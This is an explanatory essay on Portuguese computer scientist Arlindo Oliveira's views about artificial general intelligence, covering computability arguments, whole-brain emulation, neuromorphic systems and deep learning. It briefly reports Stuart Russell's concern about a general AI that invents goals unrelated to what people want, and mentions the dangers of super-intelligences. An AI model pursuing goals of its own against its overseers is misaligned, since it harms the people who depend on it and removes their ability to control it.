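# Arlindo Oliveira on the possible routes to artificial general intelligence

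## Why Oliveira thinks machine intelligence is possible, and which routes he considers

Arlindo Oliveira (born 1963) is a Portuguese computer scientist who works on machine learning, algorithms and computational biology. He received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1994. According to the *Curriculum Vitae* published by Caixa Geral de Depósitos, a Portuguese bank on whose board he sits, he headed Instituto Superior Técnico, the engineering school of the University of Lisbon, from 2012 to 2019. He is still a professor there and chairs the research institute INESC. His books on artificial intelligence are *The Digital Mind* (2017), *Inteligência Artificial* (2019) and *A Inteligência Artificial Generativa* (2025). According to INESC-ID's *Arlindo Oliveira and the Future of AI*, he became chair of the committee that monitors Portugal's national AI agenda in early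 2025.

Much of Oliveira's writing for general readers concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the flexibility, adaptability and competence of a human across tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for a talk, Oliveira (2025) characterises AGI by human-level intelligence, adaptability and "open-ended possibilities". Narrow AI systems already exist. Engineers build or train each one for a single kind of task, such as playing chess or reading a medical scan, and it cannot take up another. Oliveira starts from the theory of computation when he considers whether anything rules out AGI.

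### The argument from computation

Oliveira sets out the argument in a chapter written with Mário Figueiredo, a colleague at Instituto Superior Técnico, for *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2024), which Oliveira co-edited with Sousa Antunes, Freitas and others. The chapter begins with the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held in *Leviathan* (1651) that reasoning is a form of arithmetic in which people add and subtract the names they use to mark their thoughts. If Hobbes is right, thinking is an operation on symbols, which raises the question of what besides a person might perform it.

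In a 1937 paper, the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, following a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine can carry out the calculations of any other if its tape holds a description of that other machine. At about the same time, Alonzo Church devised the lambda calculus, a formal system that expresses computation through functions alone. The two systems look very different but can compute exactly the same things. This equivalence led to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, or any other symbol-manipulating computer with enough memory, can calculate anything that can be calculated.

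Oliveira and Figueiredo admit that this formulation is somewhat circular, since it does not define "can be calculated". The thesis is not a theorem, although it builds on the proven equivalence of the two systems. It also does not imply that a program can answer every well-posed question. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever end.

If the brain reasons by manipulating symbols, as Hobbes thought, and all sufficiently capable symbol-manipulating machines can compute the same things, as the Church–Turing thesis implies, then a computer could do what a brain does and be as intelligent as a human. Oliveira and Figueiredo qualify this conclusion with "arguably", and they are right to, because it depends mostly on Hobbes's premise. Church and Turing proved results about formal systems, not brains. The argument would be better with the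 more cautious premise that a computer can reproduce the physical processes in a brain, whatever they are, accurately enough. That premise doesn't require a theory of what thoughts consist of.

The two authors also report two reservations that divide their field. Some researchers suspect that the substrate, the physical material that carries out a computation, matters, so that neurons might achieve something transistors cannot. Others accept the conclusion in principle but think it irrelevant in practice. The mathematics is consistent with this second view. Universality sets no limit on time or memory, so a calculation that would outlast the Sun still counts as possible, and a proof that a suitable program exists doesn't show how to write it.

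### Turing's objections, and Oliveira's

In 1950 Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine, and tries to tell which is which. Hiding them keeps the machine's lack of a human body from biasing the interrogator. Oliveira and Figueiredo concede that the test has weaknesses because it measures likeness to a human. A machine far more intelligent than any person could fail if it didn't hide its skill at mathematics.

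The 1950 paper also lists nine objections to thinking machines, and the two authors discuss them all. Some are now dated, such as telepathy, which Turing took seriously as a difficulty for his test and the two authors dismiss because it does not exist. Others remain familiar, such as the claim that only a being with an immortal soul can think. Another familiar objection comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer and argued that such a machine could never create anything new. Turing answered that instructions might become so complex that a machine following them would produce something new.

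Two of the nine objections bear directly on the argument from computation. One relies on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. John Lucas and Roger Penrose later developed the objection, arguing that a machine is such a system and must miss these truths, while a human mathematician can see them, so the mind is not a machine. Turing replied that nobody had shown the human brain to be free of the same limits, and Oliveira and Figueiredo agree with him. One reason to accept the reply is that a mathematician who recognises such a statement as true is assuming that the system is consistent, and a machine can also prove that the statement holds if the system is consistent. To claim more, the mathematician would need to know for certain that their own reasoning is consistent, and people do not seem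 to know this.

The other objection comes from physiology. Computers handle discrete symbols, while brains work with continuous quantities, and in theory a machine that computes with exact real numbers is more powerful than one limited to symbols. Turing answered that a well-programmed symbol machine can come close enough to the continuous machine's results. Oliveira and Figueiredo grant that the objection still has some force, and that many philosophers and scientists still believe no symbol machine can accurately emulate a brain.

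A digital computer can only approximate a continuous brain, and how much this matters depends on what one wants to build. Continuous machines are more powerful in theory because they have unlimited precision, but noise in living tissue makes it doubtful that a brain could exploit that. Approximation does fail at following one particular brain indefinitely, since small rounding errors in a chaotic system grow until the simulation diverges from the original. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to predict what a given person will do next, but it matters much less to someone who wants a machine that thinks as well as a person, because the brain's own noise would also have made it behave differently on another day.

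The authors think none of the objections on the full list is strong enough to rule out thinking machines, but they add that this does not prove machines can think. In the 2025 slides, under the heading "Pipe dream or the inevitable future?", Oliveira gives a shorter list. He drops telepathy, groups Lovelace's complaint with other supposed disabilities such as the inability to love or feel pain, and widens the objection from continuity to include quantum mechanics and chaos. He also adds an objection with no counterpart in Turing, that AGI will always be beyond human technology. This is the most extreme form of the "irrelevant in practice" reservation, and answering it requires a way of building the machine, not a theorem about computability.

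### Three routes to a digital mind

Oliveira calls a mind that runs on a computer a digital mind, whether engineers design it from scratch or copy it from a brain. The abstract of his April 2017 talk, which appears in NOVA LINCS's *Digital Minds* (2021), describes such minds as "either artificial or natural". Singularity University, a training company that lists him among its experts, makes a similar distinction in an undated profile, in which AGI comes "either by direct emulation or by some other approach". Because "some other approach" covers two rather different projects, it is clearer to count three routes.

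- **Emulating a brain.** Whole-brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and running a simulation detailed enough to behave as that brain does. The builders would have to know what the parts do and how they connect, but they would not need to understand why the whole is intelligent.
- **Building on the brain's principles.** Here researchers reverse-engineer the brain: they work out how it computes and then build machines that compute in the same way, without copying any individual. Hardware or software whose design follows the structure of neurons and synapses is neuromorphic.
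- **Reaching the same results by other means.** Engineers may take hints from biology or ignore it. In practice this route now consists chiefly of machines that learn from data.

The 2017 book discusses all three routes. André Martins, who spoke in the same 2019 lecture series as Oliveira, illustrated the last route with the usual comparison that birds inspired the builders of aircraft, yet aeroplanes do not flap their wings. His comparison appears in *Inteligência Artificial*, a booklet by Russell, Domingos and colleagues that accompanied the series.

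The argument from computation supports some of the three routes more strongly than others. Emulation requires a computer to reproduce the physics of the brain down to whatever level turns out to matter, so doubts about substrate and continuity weaken the case for it most. Learning requires only that some program can produce intelligent behaviour and that training can find that program.

### Why hand-written rules failed at perception

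From the 1950s, researchers first tried to write intelligence down as rules for manipulating symbols, rather than build machines that learn. They started with the abilities that seemed most advanced. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had a program that proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and in 1959 Arthur Samuel published a checkers program that could beat him. Simon and Marvin Minsky were among those who predicted in the 1960s that machines would match every human function within three decades.

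Progress in AI stalled on tasks that small children do without effort. A robot that could stack blocks in a simplified test world could not cope with a kitchen, and no set of rules could reliably pick out a face or follow speech. This pattern is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In Oliveira's version, theorem proving, world-class chess and route planning are relatively easy to program, while recognising faces and walking around a room are very hard.

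Figueiredo offers an explanation for the paradox in an essay in *Inteligência Artificial*, an earlier booklet by Figueiredo, Coheur and colleagues from the same lecture series. A programmer who writes rules depends on experts to explain how they reach their decisions, but much of perception is not fully conscious. A cardiologist can recognize a heart murmur by ear but may be unable to describe what makes it one in terms a computer could use. On this account, the paradox comes from the limits of what people can put into words, so it does not limit a machine that gets its knowledge in some other way.

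### Learning from examples

Turing had suggested another way in 1950: write a program that resembles a child's mind, and educate it. Machine learning follows this idea by fitting a program's behaviour to examples or experience. In their chapter for Sousa Antunes and colleagues, Oliveira and Figueiredo explain it with the weather. Suppose a program receives the latitudes of several cities along with their average winter temperatures, and has to guess the temperature of a city it has not seen. The simplest method assumes a straight-line relationship:

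temperature ≈ a + b × latitude

The program picks the values of a and b that bring its predictions closest to the recorded temperatures, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. The fit will not be exact, because local conditions differ, but adding other inputs, such as distance from the sea, improves it. The programmer does not specify how temperature depends on latitude, and the same code could relate a country's average income to its energy use. The examples used for fitting form the training set. A separate test set is used to check whether the program also predicts accurately on new examples.

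Classifying photographs is formally the same problem. A colour image of one million pixels consists of three million numbers, three for each pixel, and the output is a label such as "dog" or "car". But the task is much harder, because no simple formula links the brightness of individual pixels to the presence of a dog. The program has to find features such as eyes, whiskers or wheels and determine how they are arranged. It also needs far more examples. ImageNet, a collection that many researchers have used for training, holds more than 14 million images in over 20,000 categories, labelled by people.

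Neural networks are the most successful tool for problems of this size. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. In the first model, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, the neuron fired only when the total crossed a threshold. Modern networks use a more gradual response, so a small change in a weight produces a small change in the output.

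Training begins with weights that give poor answers. The network processes an example, and the training algorithm compares its output with the correct one and computes an error, E. The algorithm then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to find how much each weight w contributed to E, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new w = w − η × (∂E/∂w)

The fraction ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The backward pass is called backpropagation. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams introduced it to neural networks under that name in 1986, though related methods in control theory date back to the 1960s. Over many repetitions, a network with many layers, the kind used in deep learning, learns to detect edges in its first layer, then lines and shapes, and eventually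 whole faces or objects. Learning avoids the cardiologist's difficulty because the programmer never has to describe what a face looks like.

It is less clear which of the three routes such a network belongs to. Oliveira says connectionists, the researchers who favour neural networks, believe that learning is what the brain does and that the task is to reverse-engineer it. Networks for vision do arrange their layers in a way inspired by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the mammalian visual system. But Oliveira and Figueiredo warn against assuming that these networks process information as the brain does. Most of the networks they considered could solve one specific problem and could not choose which problems to tackle. A brain also organises itself during childhood, keeps memories for life and pursues changing goals, through mechanisms that they describe as essentially unknown and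 absent from artificial networks. Deep learning is therefore closer to the third route than the connectionist view implies, because nearly everything beyond the outline of the design comes from data rather than biology.

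## The Digital Mind (2017): emulating the brain, imitating it, or doing without it

Learning from data is only one of three routes in *The Digital Mind*, which MIT Press published in March 2017. Oliveira (2017) gives each route a section in chapter 10, "Brains, Minds, and Machines". The first covers synthetic intelligences, which engineers design without copying a brain, the second neuromorphic systems, and the third whole-brain emulation. Earlier chapters spend about a hundred pages on biology, from genomes and neurons to the methods for slicing, imaging and simulating brain tissue.

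According to Bellantoni's 2017 review of Oliveira's book *The Digital Mind*, which has the same title as the book, Oliveira already held that a computer could in principle do what a brain does. MIT Press, in its description of the book, credits him with the bolder view that it is difficult to argue that digital minds will not come into existence.

### Designing a mind, or borrowing the brain's design

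A synthetic intelligence needs algorithms, computing power and usually a great deal of data, but no brain scan and no theory of how neurons produce thought. Chapter 5 supplies the background. It runs from early AI through machine learning and neural networks to Bayes's formula, a rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence comes in:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

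Nothing in the formula refers to neurons, so a machine could learn by it without resembling a brain at all.

By 2017 this route had produced strong narrow systems and nothing general. That November the magazine *Visão* interviewed Oliveira under the headline "Today's systems cannot be considered digital minds!", according to Instituto Superior Técnico's *In the Media* list. In an undated talk description for Singularity University, he points out that programs had learned to play Go from scratch, but that deep networks for vision were still very far from human ability even in simple perception problems. Bellantoni reports that the digital minds he envisages would probably have experiences radically different from ours. She adds that, as they teach themselves more, their methods may become as mysterious as our own.

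The book gives neuromorphic systems only three pages. Their builders first have to find out which of the brain's principles are worth borrowing. One candidate is keeping memory and processing together. A conventional computer separates them and uses much of its time and energy moving data between them, whereas a synapse both holds a connection's strength and applies it. Chips that imitate this arrangement already existed when the book came out, but they had drawbacks. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that analogue versions suffer from electrical noise and small differences between components. Some designs also store each value with very few bits.

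Bellantoni writes that Oliveira expects neuromorphic systems "soon". I can't tell how far to rely on that word, because in the same sentence she describes these systems as synthetic intelligences capable of whole-brain emulation. This conflates three topics that the book covers under separate headings, and an emulation could just as well run on an ordinary computer.

### Copying a brain, step by step

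In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two ways of moving a mind from a brain to a computer. Engineers could gradually replace parts of a living brain, or they could scan the brain and load the result into a computer. Most technical work concerns the scanning method, and Oliveira covers its two steps in the chapter 9 sections "Slicing and Dicing" and "Brain Simulation".

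The work starts with a dead brain, which technicians preserve, cut into extremely thin slices and photograph with an electron microscope. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) puts the necessary resolution at about 10 nanometres in each direction. He also cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that images of a whole mouse brain would fill about 500 petabytes. A human brain has over two thousand times the volume, so its images would fill more than a million petabytes at the same resolution.

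Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images to produce a connectome, a wiring diagram of the brain. Its typical mistakes are breaking one neuron into several pieces and fusing several neurons into one, and people have to find and correct them. According to Schons, that takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which has far more branches. Linssen and Koene warn that any connections still missing could leave the emulated person with amnesia, because memories probably depend on which synapses exist.

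A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts or how quickly each neuron recovers after firing. The next step is to describe every neuron and synapse mathematically and find values for the parameters. Even a simple digital neuron has between 100 and 10,000 parameters. Researchers would ideally adjust these values until the model matched recordings of the same brain at work. No such recordings exist for a human brain, so they would have to infer each cell's behaviour from its shape and chemistry, using rules worked out on smaller samples.

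The computer can then run the model. It stores the state of the whole network, x, and moves it forward in short time steps:

x(t + Δt) ≈ x(t) + Δt × f(x(t), p, u(t))

Here p stands for the parameters, u(t) for signals arriving from the senses, and f for the equations that govern the cells. Smaller time steps approximate the brain's continuous activity more closely, but halving Δt typically doubles the computation. The model also needs a body, real or simulated, to supply the input and carry out its decisions.

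The last step is to compare the emulation with the original, though chaos rules out an exact match over time. Linssen and Koene propose two kinds of test. One compares the activity of the simulated network with that of the biological one, and the other measures the emulated person's skills in many areas. They call the degree of agreement fidelity, and concede that there is no settled way to reduce it to one number.

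Researchers were far from completing this sequence when Oliveira was writing. In October 2015 the New Statesman (2015) reported that a team in Lausanne had simulated a fragment of rat brain with 31,000 neurons and about 40 million synapses. The work had taken 82 scientists 20 years. Encouragingly, the simulated cells fired in patterns resembling those of real cells, but a rat has some 200 million neurons, so the fragment held only about one in every 6,500.

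### Computing power, energy and understanding

Bellantoni reports three main obstacles in the book: the processing power an emulation would need, the energy it would use, and researchers' poor understanding of the brain. She describes the first two as entirely technical, though not small. Even if technology keeps growing exponentially, adequate computing power may be several decades away.

That sits oddly with the publisher's description, which has computers already "almost as powerful as the human brain itself". A rough calculation, which is not Oliveira's, shows how both statements could be true. Suppose a brain has 100 trillion synapses and each is active 10 times a second:

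10¹⁴ synapses × 10 events per second = 10¹⁵ events per second

If a computer needs 1,000 operations to simulate each event, the total becomes:

10¹⁵ events per second × 1,000 operations = 10¹⁸ operations per second

The fastest supercomputer of 2017, China's Sunway TaihuLight, performed about 10¹⁷ operations a second. That is a hundred times the brain's rate of synaptic events, but a tenth of the rate needed to simulate them.

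The 1,000 in this calculation is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. One operation might be enough if a synapse is only a fixed weight, but a million might be too few if the chemistry inside it matters, which would raise the total to 10²¹ or more. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes eleven levels of detail, ranging from one equation for a whole population of neurons to a model of individual molecules. Nobody knows which level is sufficient, and this uncertainty is far larger than the uncertainty about the number of synapses or how often they fire.

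Recent estimates for simple neurons still vary considerably. Schons allows one million to ten million operations a second per neuron, or between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ for the brain's 86 billion neurons. His estimate for the hardware to run such a model is higher, at about 10¹⁹ operations a second, or some 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train neural networks. Even these would spend most of their time moving data. At a typical few hundred watts each, they would draw something like ten megawatts, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. For a single emulation, energy is therefore more a question of cost than of feasibility, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted thousands.

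Bellantoni suspects that poor understanding of the brain is the most serious constraint, and asks how anyone could build an emulator while so much of thought remains unexplained. Advocates of emulation have a partial answer, since they hope to copy biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it", as Sandberg put it in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (2013). Reverse-engineering requires much more understanding, because its builders must decide which features of the brain to keep, and synthetic intelligence requires the least. Bellantoni treats the routes as one, which makes ignorance of the brain look like an obstacle to digital minds in general, when it mainly obstructs the two routes that start from biology.

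### Is the wiring diagram enough?

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum thinks even the partial answer is too optimistic. In *Everything and More* (2022), he argues that a wiring diagram leaves out much of what makes a mind work, although emulation attracts people because it seems to need nothing else. The diagram omits neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons behave. They can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, or silence an entire circuit. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose roughly 300 neurons researchers mapped in 1986, every neuron and synapse is subject to them. Drugs that calm or excite people work within minutes, probably without altering the wiring.

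Mandelbaum derives a dilemma from this. The mind may depend on functions below the level of the neuron, in which case an emulation must include far more detail, possibly down to single molecules, and becomes unfeasible for the foreseeable future. Or consciousness may depend on the biological material itself, as the philosopher Ned Block holds, in which case no program will have it.

Block's case draws on an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. If a cue then indicates one row, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is, but without a cue they can name only three or four in total. Block concludes that they consciously saw all twelve. He infers that experience includes more than the mind makes available for reasoning and speech, so theories that define consciousness by that availability must be wrong. Other researchers dispute this reading,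 and Mandelbaum claims only that Block's theory is still a serious possibility.

Defenders of emulation accept the facts about neuromodulators. Linssen and Koene include them in a list of things a model might need to cover, with gene regulation, ion channels and the brain's non-neuronal cells. They see each addition as a trade-off, because more detail brings the model closer to the original but requires more measurement and computation. They expect tests to show when the result is good enough. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise asked for all the relevant properties of a brain, and never equated those with its wiring.

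Mandelbaum is right that wiring alone is not enough, and the worm is good evidence. McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* quotes Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains, as saying that scientists have had the worm's complete diagram for decades and still can't emulate its brain. But the dilemma leaves out the many levels of detail between wiring and individual molecules. A model can treat the local concentration of dopamine as one more variable without tracking each molecule, and nobody has shown whether that would be detailed enough. Linssen and Koene assume that emulation is feasible so that they can discuss how to test it.

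Mandelbaum also argues that wanting something seems to involve feeling, so an emulation without feelings might want nothing and do nothing. This matters a great deal to people who hope to survive as software, but it is a weaker objection to AGI. If a simulation accurately reproduced the brain's activity, including the activity behind a decision to get up and work, it would send the same commands to its simulated muscles whether or not it felt anything.

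### Brain mapping and emulation in 2025 and 2026

Since the book was published, progress has been quick for small brains but slow for large ones. The table is based on Schons, a physician who led a 2025 report on the state of the field. The neuron count for zebrafish is a common estimate.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Best recording or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | Complete | Recordings cover about half the neurons, for a few minutes |
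| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | In progress | Recording of 70,000 neurons in one fish during behaviour |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Model of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | Small pieces only | Model of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | None at this level of detail | Simplified model with estimated wiring |

The fly model, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2024, uses the animal's actual connectome. When the researchers sent simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons, activity spread through the network much as it does in a real fly. But they had to silence most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model cannot fly, learn or court a mate.

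In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated all 86 billion neurons in the human brain on 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120 of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain. The experiment shows that computers can now handle that many neurons, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone can obtain the data needed to make them behave like a particular brain.

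Schons considers such data the main bottleneck. The worm, for example, twists too much under the microscope for anyone to record all its neurons as it crawls. In larger animals, optical methods can record up to a million neurons about 20 times a second. Recording a whole human brain at 200 times a second would take 17.2 trillion measurements every second, far more than any existing technique can make.

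The cost of mapping a brain's wiring, or connectome, has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 per neuron for recent maps of small animals. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome could take 17 years, and that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program that cuts the proofreading by a factor of about 80. Other researchers now swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, or label each neuron with its own colour code. Schons thinks these methods could produce a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years.

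His forecast for humans is much less certain. If emulation first succeeds in an animal with fewer than a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But he says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. It would also combine data from many brains, so it would not reproduce any particular person. Such a composite might count as AGI, but it would not strictly be a whole-brain emulation, and it would not raise the puzzles about originals and duplicates that Oliveira discusses in chapter 11.

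### Timing and the singularity

Oliveira leaves the technological singularity, the point after which change would be too fast for people to foresee, to his last chapter, "Speculations". The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design a better machine would start a runaway "intelligence explosion". Brain emulation could lead there, because owners of a digital brain could copy it cheaply, run it faster than a living one and set the copies to work on better machines. The chapter also discusses the dangers of super-intelligences and why no other civilisation has made itself known. Oliveira seems to have seen promise as well as danger in such minds. In April 2018 he talked to the newspaper *Jornal de Negócios* about digital minds as the possible future of the human race, able to travel between the stars.

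Neither the publisher nor Bellantoni reports a date for any of this. The "several decades" in her review applies to computing power, one of three obstacles, and phrases such as "not too distant future" are her own. Oliveira also gave no year in the abstract of his April 2017 talk, although the talk's title, as recorded by NOVA LINCS, was a question about whether digital minds were science fiction or "near future reality".

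Exponential growth, a main theme of the book, is less help with dates than it may appear. If computing power doubles every T years and has to grow by a factor of F, the wait is:

wait = T × log₂ F

With a doubling every two years, a thousandfold shortfall takes about 20 years to close and a millionfold shortfall about 40. These figures are again illustrative and not Oliveira's. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, so F could be a thousand, a million or some other number. The formula does not apply to progress in understanding the brain.

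Others gave timelines. Henry Markram, who led the Lausanne project, suggested in 2012 that digital brains might represent a whole brain by 2020, which turned out to be far too optimistic. Eliasmith, a Canadian researcher who builds large brain models, proposed a fifty-year timeline for artificial minds. Sandberg estimated in 2014 that there was a 50% chance of whole-brain emulation by 2064.

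## The 2019 essay: general AI as a distant and uncertain goal

Oliveira returned to the question of when general AI might arrive in a three-page essay, "Inteligência Artificial Geral: ficção científica ou futura realidade?" ("Artificial General Intelligence: science fiction or future reality?"). Culturgest, a Lisbon arts centre, published it in 2019 in the booklet by Russell, Domingos and colleagues. The title resembles the one NOVA LINCS records for his April 2017 talk, but omits "near" before "future reality".

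### "Idiots savants"

Oliveira writes that seven decades of research had produced systems that equal or beat people at particular tasks, such as finding objects in images, playing board games or analysing contracts. He calls them "idiots savants", an old term for people with one extraordinary skill and severe limitations elsewhere. His example is a program that has learned from thousands of earlier diagnoses to detect cancer in MRI scans and can do nothing else. It does not understand the consequences of a diagnosis, has no empathy for the patient and does not care if someone switches it off.

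Only some of these shortcomings matter for AGI. The booklet's glossary, which Culturgest credits to Oliveira, Ana Paiva and Mário Figueiredo for the whole series, describes AGI as "purely theoretical" and says nobody has methods to build it. AGI has to be flexible, so a program that cannot move from scans to contracts does not qualify, but a program without empathy still could. In the essay, Oliveira sets a higher standard for truly intelligent systems, which would also have their own motivations and be conscious.

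Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Tiago Domingos interviewed for the booklet, would rather leave out the motivations, because he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to build a general AI that could invent goals unrelated to what people want. He also says that nobody has any idea how to make a machine really feel emotions. Part of the gap Oliveira sees in 2019 is therefore between the machines of the day and an artificial person, which is a more ambitious goal than AGI.

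### Is it worth doing, and does it need a body?

According to Oliveira, it was not obvious which path would lead to AGI, or even that anyone should look for one. Specialised systems are useful, and one can argue that nobody needs a machine with the whole range of human behaviour. This argument questions whether AGI is worth pursuing rather than whether it is possible, but it could affect the timing, since AGI would take longer to develop without funding.

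The other objection is that an intelligence like ours can exist only in a body that interacts with its surroundings. Oliveira reports that many scientists believe this. If they are right, no computer could have such an intelligence, although a robot might.

Russell treats this as an empirical hypothesis with little evidence behind it. Almost all the progress in perception and speech recognition had come from systems without bodies. Many people lack one or more of the usual senses, and would object strongly to being told they had no real cognitive abilities. People also adapt quickly to new bodies, for instance when they wear an exoskeleton or see through a camera on someone else's head.

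These points weaken the objection but do not refute it. Speech recognition is a narrow skill, while the objection is about general intelligence. A person who is blind from birth still touches, moves and hears, so the example shows that no single sense is necessary, but it does not show that a mind could develop without any senses. Even if a body is essential, the consequences for AGI are modest, because engineers could give the program a robot to control, as Oliveira says, or a simulated body in a simulated world, which he does not consider.

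### Three reasons to keep the possibility open

Oliveira's case in favour begins with DeepMind, the Google-owned company whose program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind combined neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a system may learn only at the end of a long series of decisions whether they turned out well. A Go program, for example, gets the result after a whole game and has to work out which moves contributed to it. In a June 2018 talk at a conference for lawyers, Oliveira recalled that Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1 and lost 4–1, to a system that had found techniques people had missed in three thousand years of play. In the essay, he writes that researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere see each such success as a step on a long staircase towards general intelligence.

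It is not clear that these steps form a single progression. Russell thinks people were probably mistaken to take AlphaGo's victory as proof that AI was suddenly approaching human intelligence. André Martins, the third contributor to write about AGI in the booklet, points out that games have well-defined rules, and that it is much harder to make decisions in an open world from observation alone. A program can play millions of games against itself, with the rules determining who won each one, but few human activities allow so much practice or have such clear outcomes.

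In the abstract of a 2019 seminar, *Will Deep Convolutional Neural Networks open the way to Artificial General Intelligence?*, Oliveira asked whether deep networks would lead to AGI or become "one more tool in the practitioners toolbox", and left the answer to the discussion.

His next reason is that nobody can guarantee that the workings of the brain, or of the evolution that produced it, will remain obscure. People who understood them better might use them in a computer. He had told the lawyers that raw computing power was no longer the obstacle, citing a comparison by the mathematician John von Neumann. A brain has roughly a million times more synapses than a processor has transistors, but the transistors work a million times faster, so their total processing power is similar. He added that this does not help, because nobody knows how the brain does its processing. In the talk, he also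 discussed slicing and scanning brains, a route the essay does not mention.

Oliveira considers a stronger argument to be that AGI may not require understanding the brain at all, because very different methods might achieve the same results. This argument is stronger because AGI would not have to wait for neuroscience, but it includes no specific method, so it makes AGI more plausible without helping to predict when it will arrive.

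The same argument leads him to suggest that an advanced intelligence may not need neurons. He took the idea much further in the book *Inteligência Artificial*, which Fundação Francisco Manuel dos Santos published in January 2019. According to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (*Inteligência Artificial representa risco para empregos e desigualdade*, 2019), he imagined intelligent computers travelling to other planets over many centuries and making human embryos there from stored genetic information.

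Oliveira writes in the essay that for the moment it was unthinkable that a machine could discover relativity, write Camões's epic *Os Lusíadas* or compose Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. But he adds that a hundred years earlier people had no transistors, atomic bombs or internet, nor even the concepts to discuss them. He exaggerates a little, since H. G. Wells had put "atomic bombs" in a novel in 1914. His list also includes only inventions that were eventually made. Martins, by contrast, points to the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which showed interplanetary travel and HAL 9000, a computer that conversed perfectly. Neither existed in 2019. The inventions Oliveira lists support his cautious conclusion that not knowing how to build something doesn't prove it will never exist, but they don't show that AGI is likely. His examples of what machines couldn't do also set an oddly high standard,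 since hardly any human could have written the Ninth Symphony.

### What deep learning was missing

Russell's doubts about deep learning concern knowledge. The world is full of separate things, and human languages have nouns, pronouns and words such as "all" and "some" for talking about them. First-order logic, a formal language that mathematicians use, has the same ability. It can state that all parents are older than their children in one line:

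∀x ∀y (Parent(x, y) → Older(x, y))

The rule applies to every family, including those the system has never encountered. Russell said a deep network has no comparable way to represent such facts, so in a real sense it knows nothing. He wanted a language that combined the expressiveness of logic with the ability to learn from data, and named probabilistic programming languages as one candidate.

His argument shows that a network does not store knowledge as a logician would write it down. This leaves open whether the network could still behave as though it had the rule. The brain is also a network of adjustable connections, and people handle "all" and "some" well.

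Martins was more favourable to neural networks and called them the most promising approach. But he thought they could not explain their decisions or reason with common sense, and he saw hope in hybrids such as neural Turing machines, which give a network a separate memory to read and write. He thought the field most lacked a mathematical theory of intelligence, comparable to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, and that progress came from adding computers, data and engineers. He compared this with the building of the Great Pyramids, which took about ten thousand workers some 30 years. With better techniques, 3,500 workers built the Empire State Building in a little over a year, whereas the Egyptians could not have built a skyscraper just by adding workers.

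Martins therefore did not expect machines to become more intelligent than people, or to converse as fluently as HAL, any time soon. But he expected them to be able to do the work of doctors, engineers, judges and financial analysts in the coming decades. The forecast about conversation was the first to become outdated, when ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

Oliveira also thought that learning systems lacked something symbolic AI had offered, but his argument was about ethics. He told the newspaper *Expresso*, in Azevedo's *É muito difícil introduzir regras morais na inteligência artificial* ("It is very difficult to introduce moral rules into artificial intelligence"), that the symbolic approach had been somewhat overtaken because the real world contains too much uncertainty. Statistical learning had replaced it, with deep learning as its leading form. A system that selects job applicants learns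 from records of who was hired, promoted or dismissed. If those records reflect racial discrimination, the system learns to discriminate, and Oliveira says there is nowhere in the system to write a rule against it.

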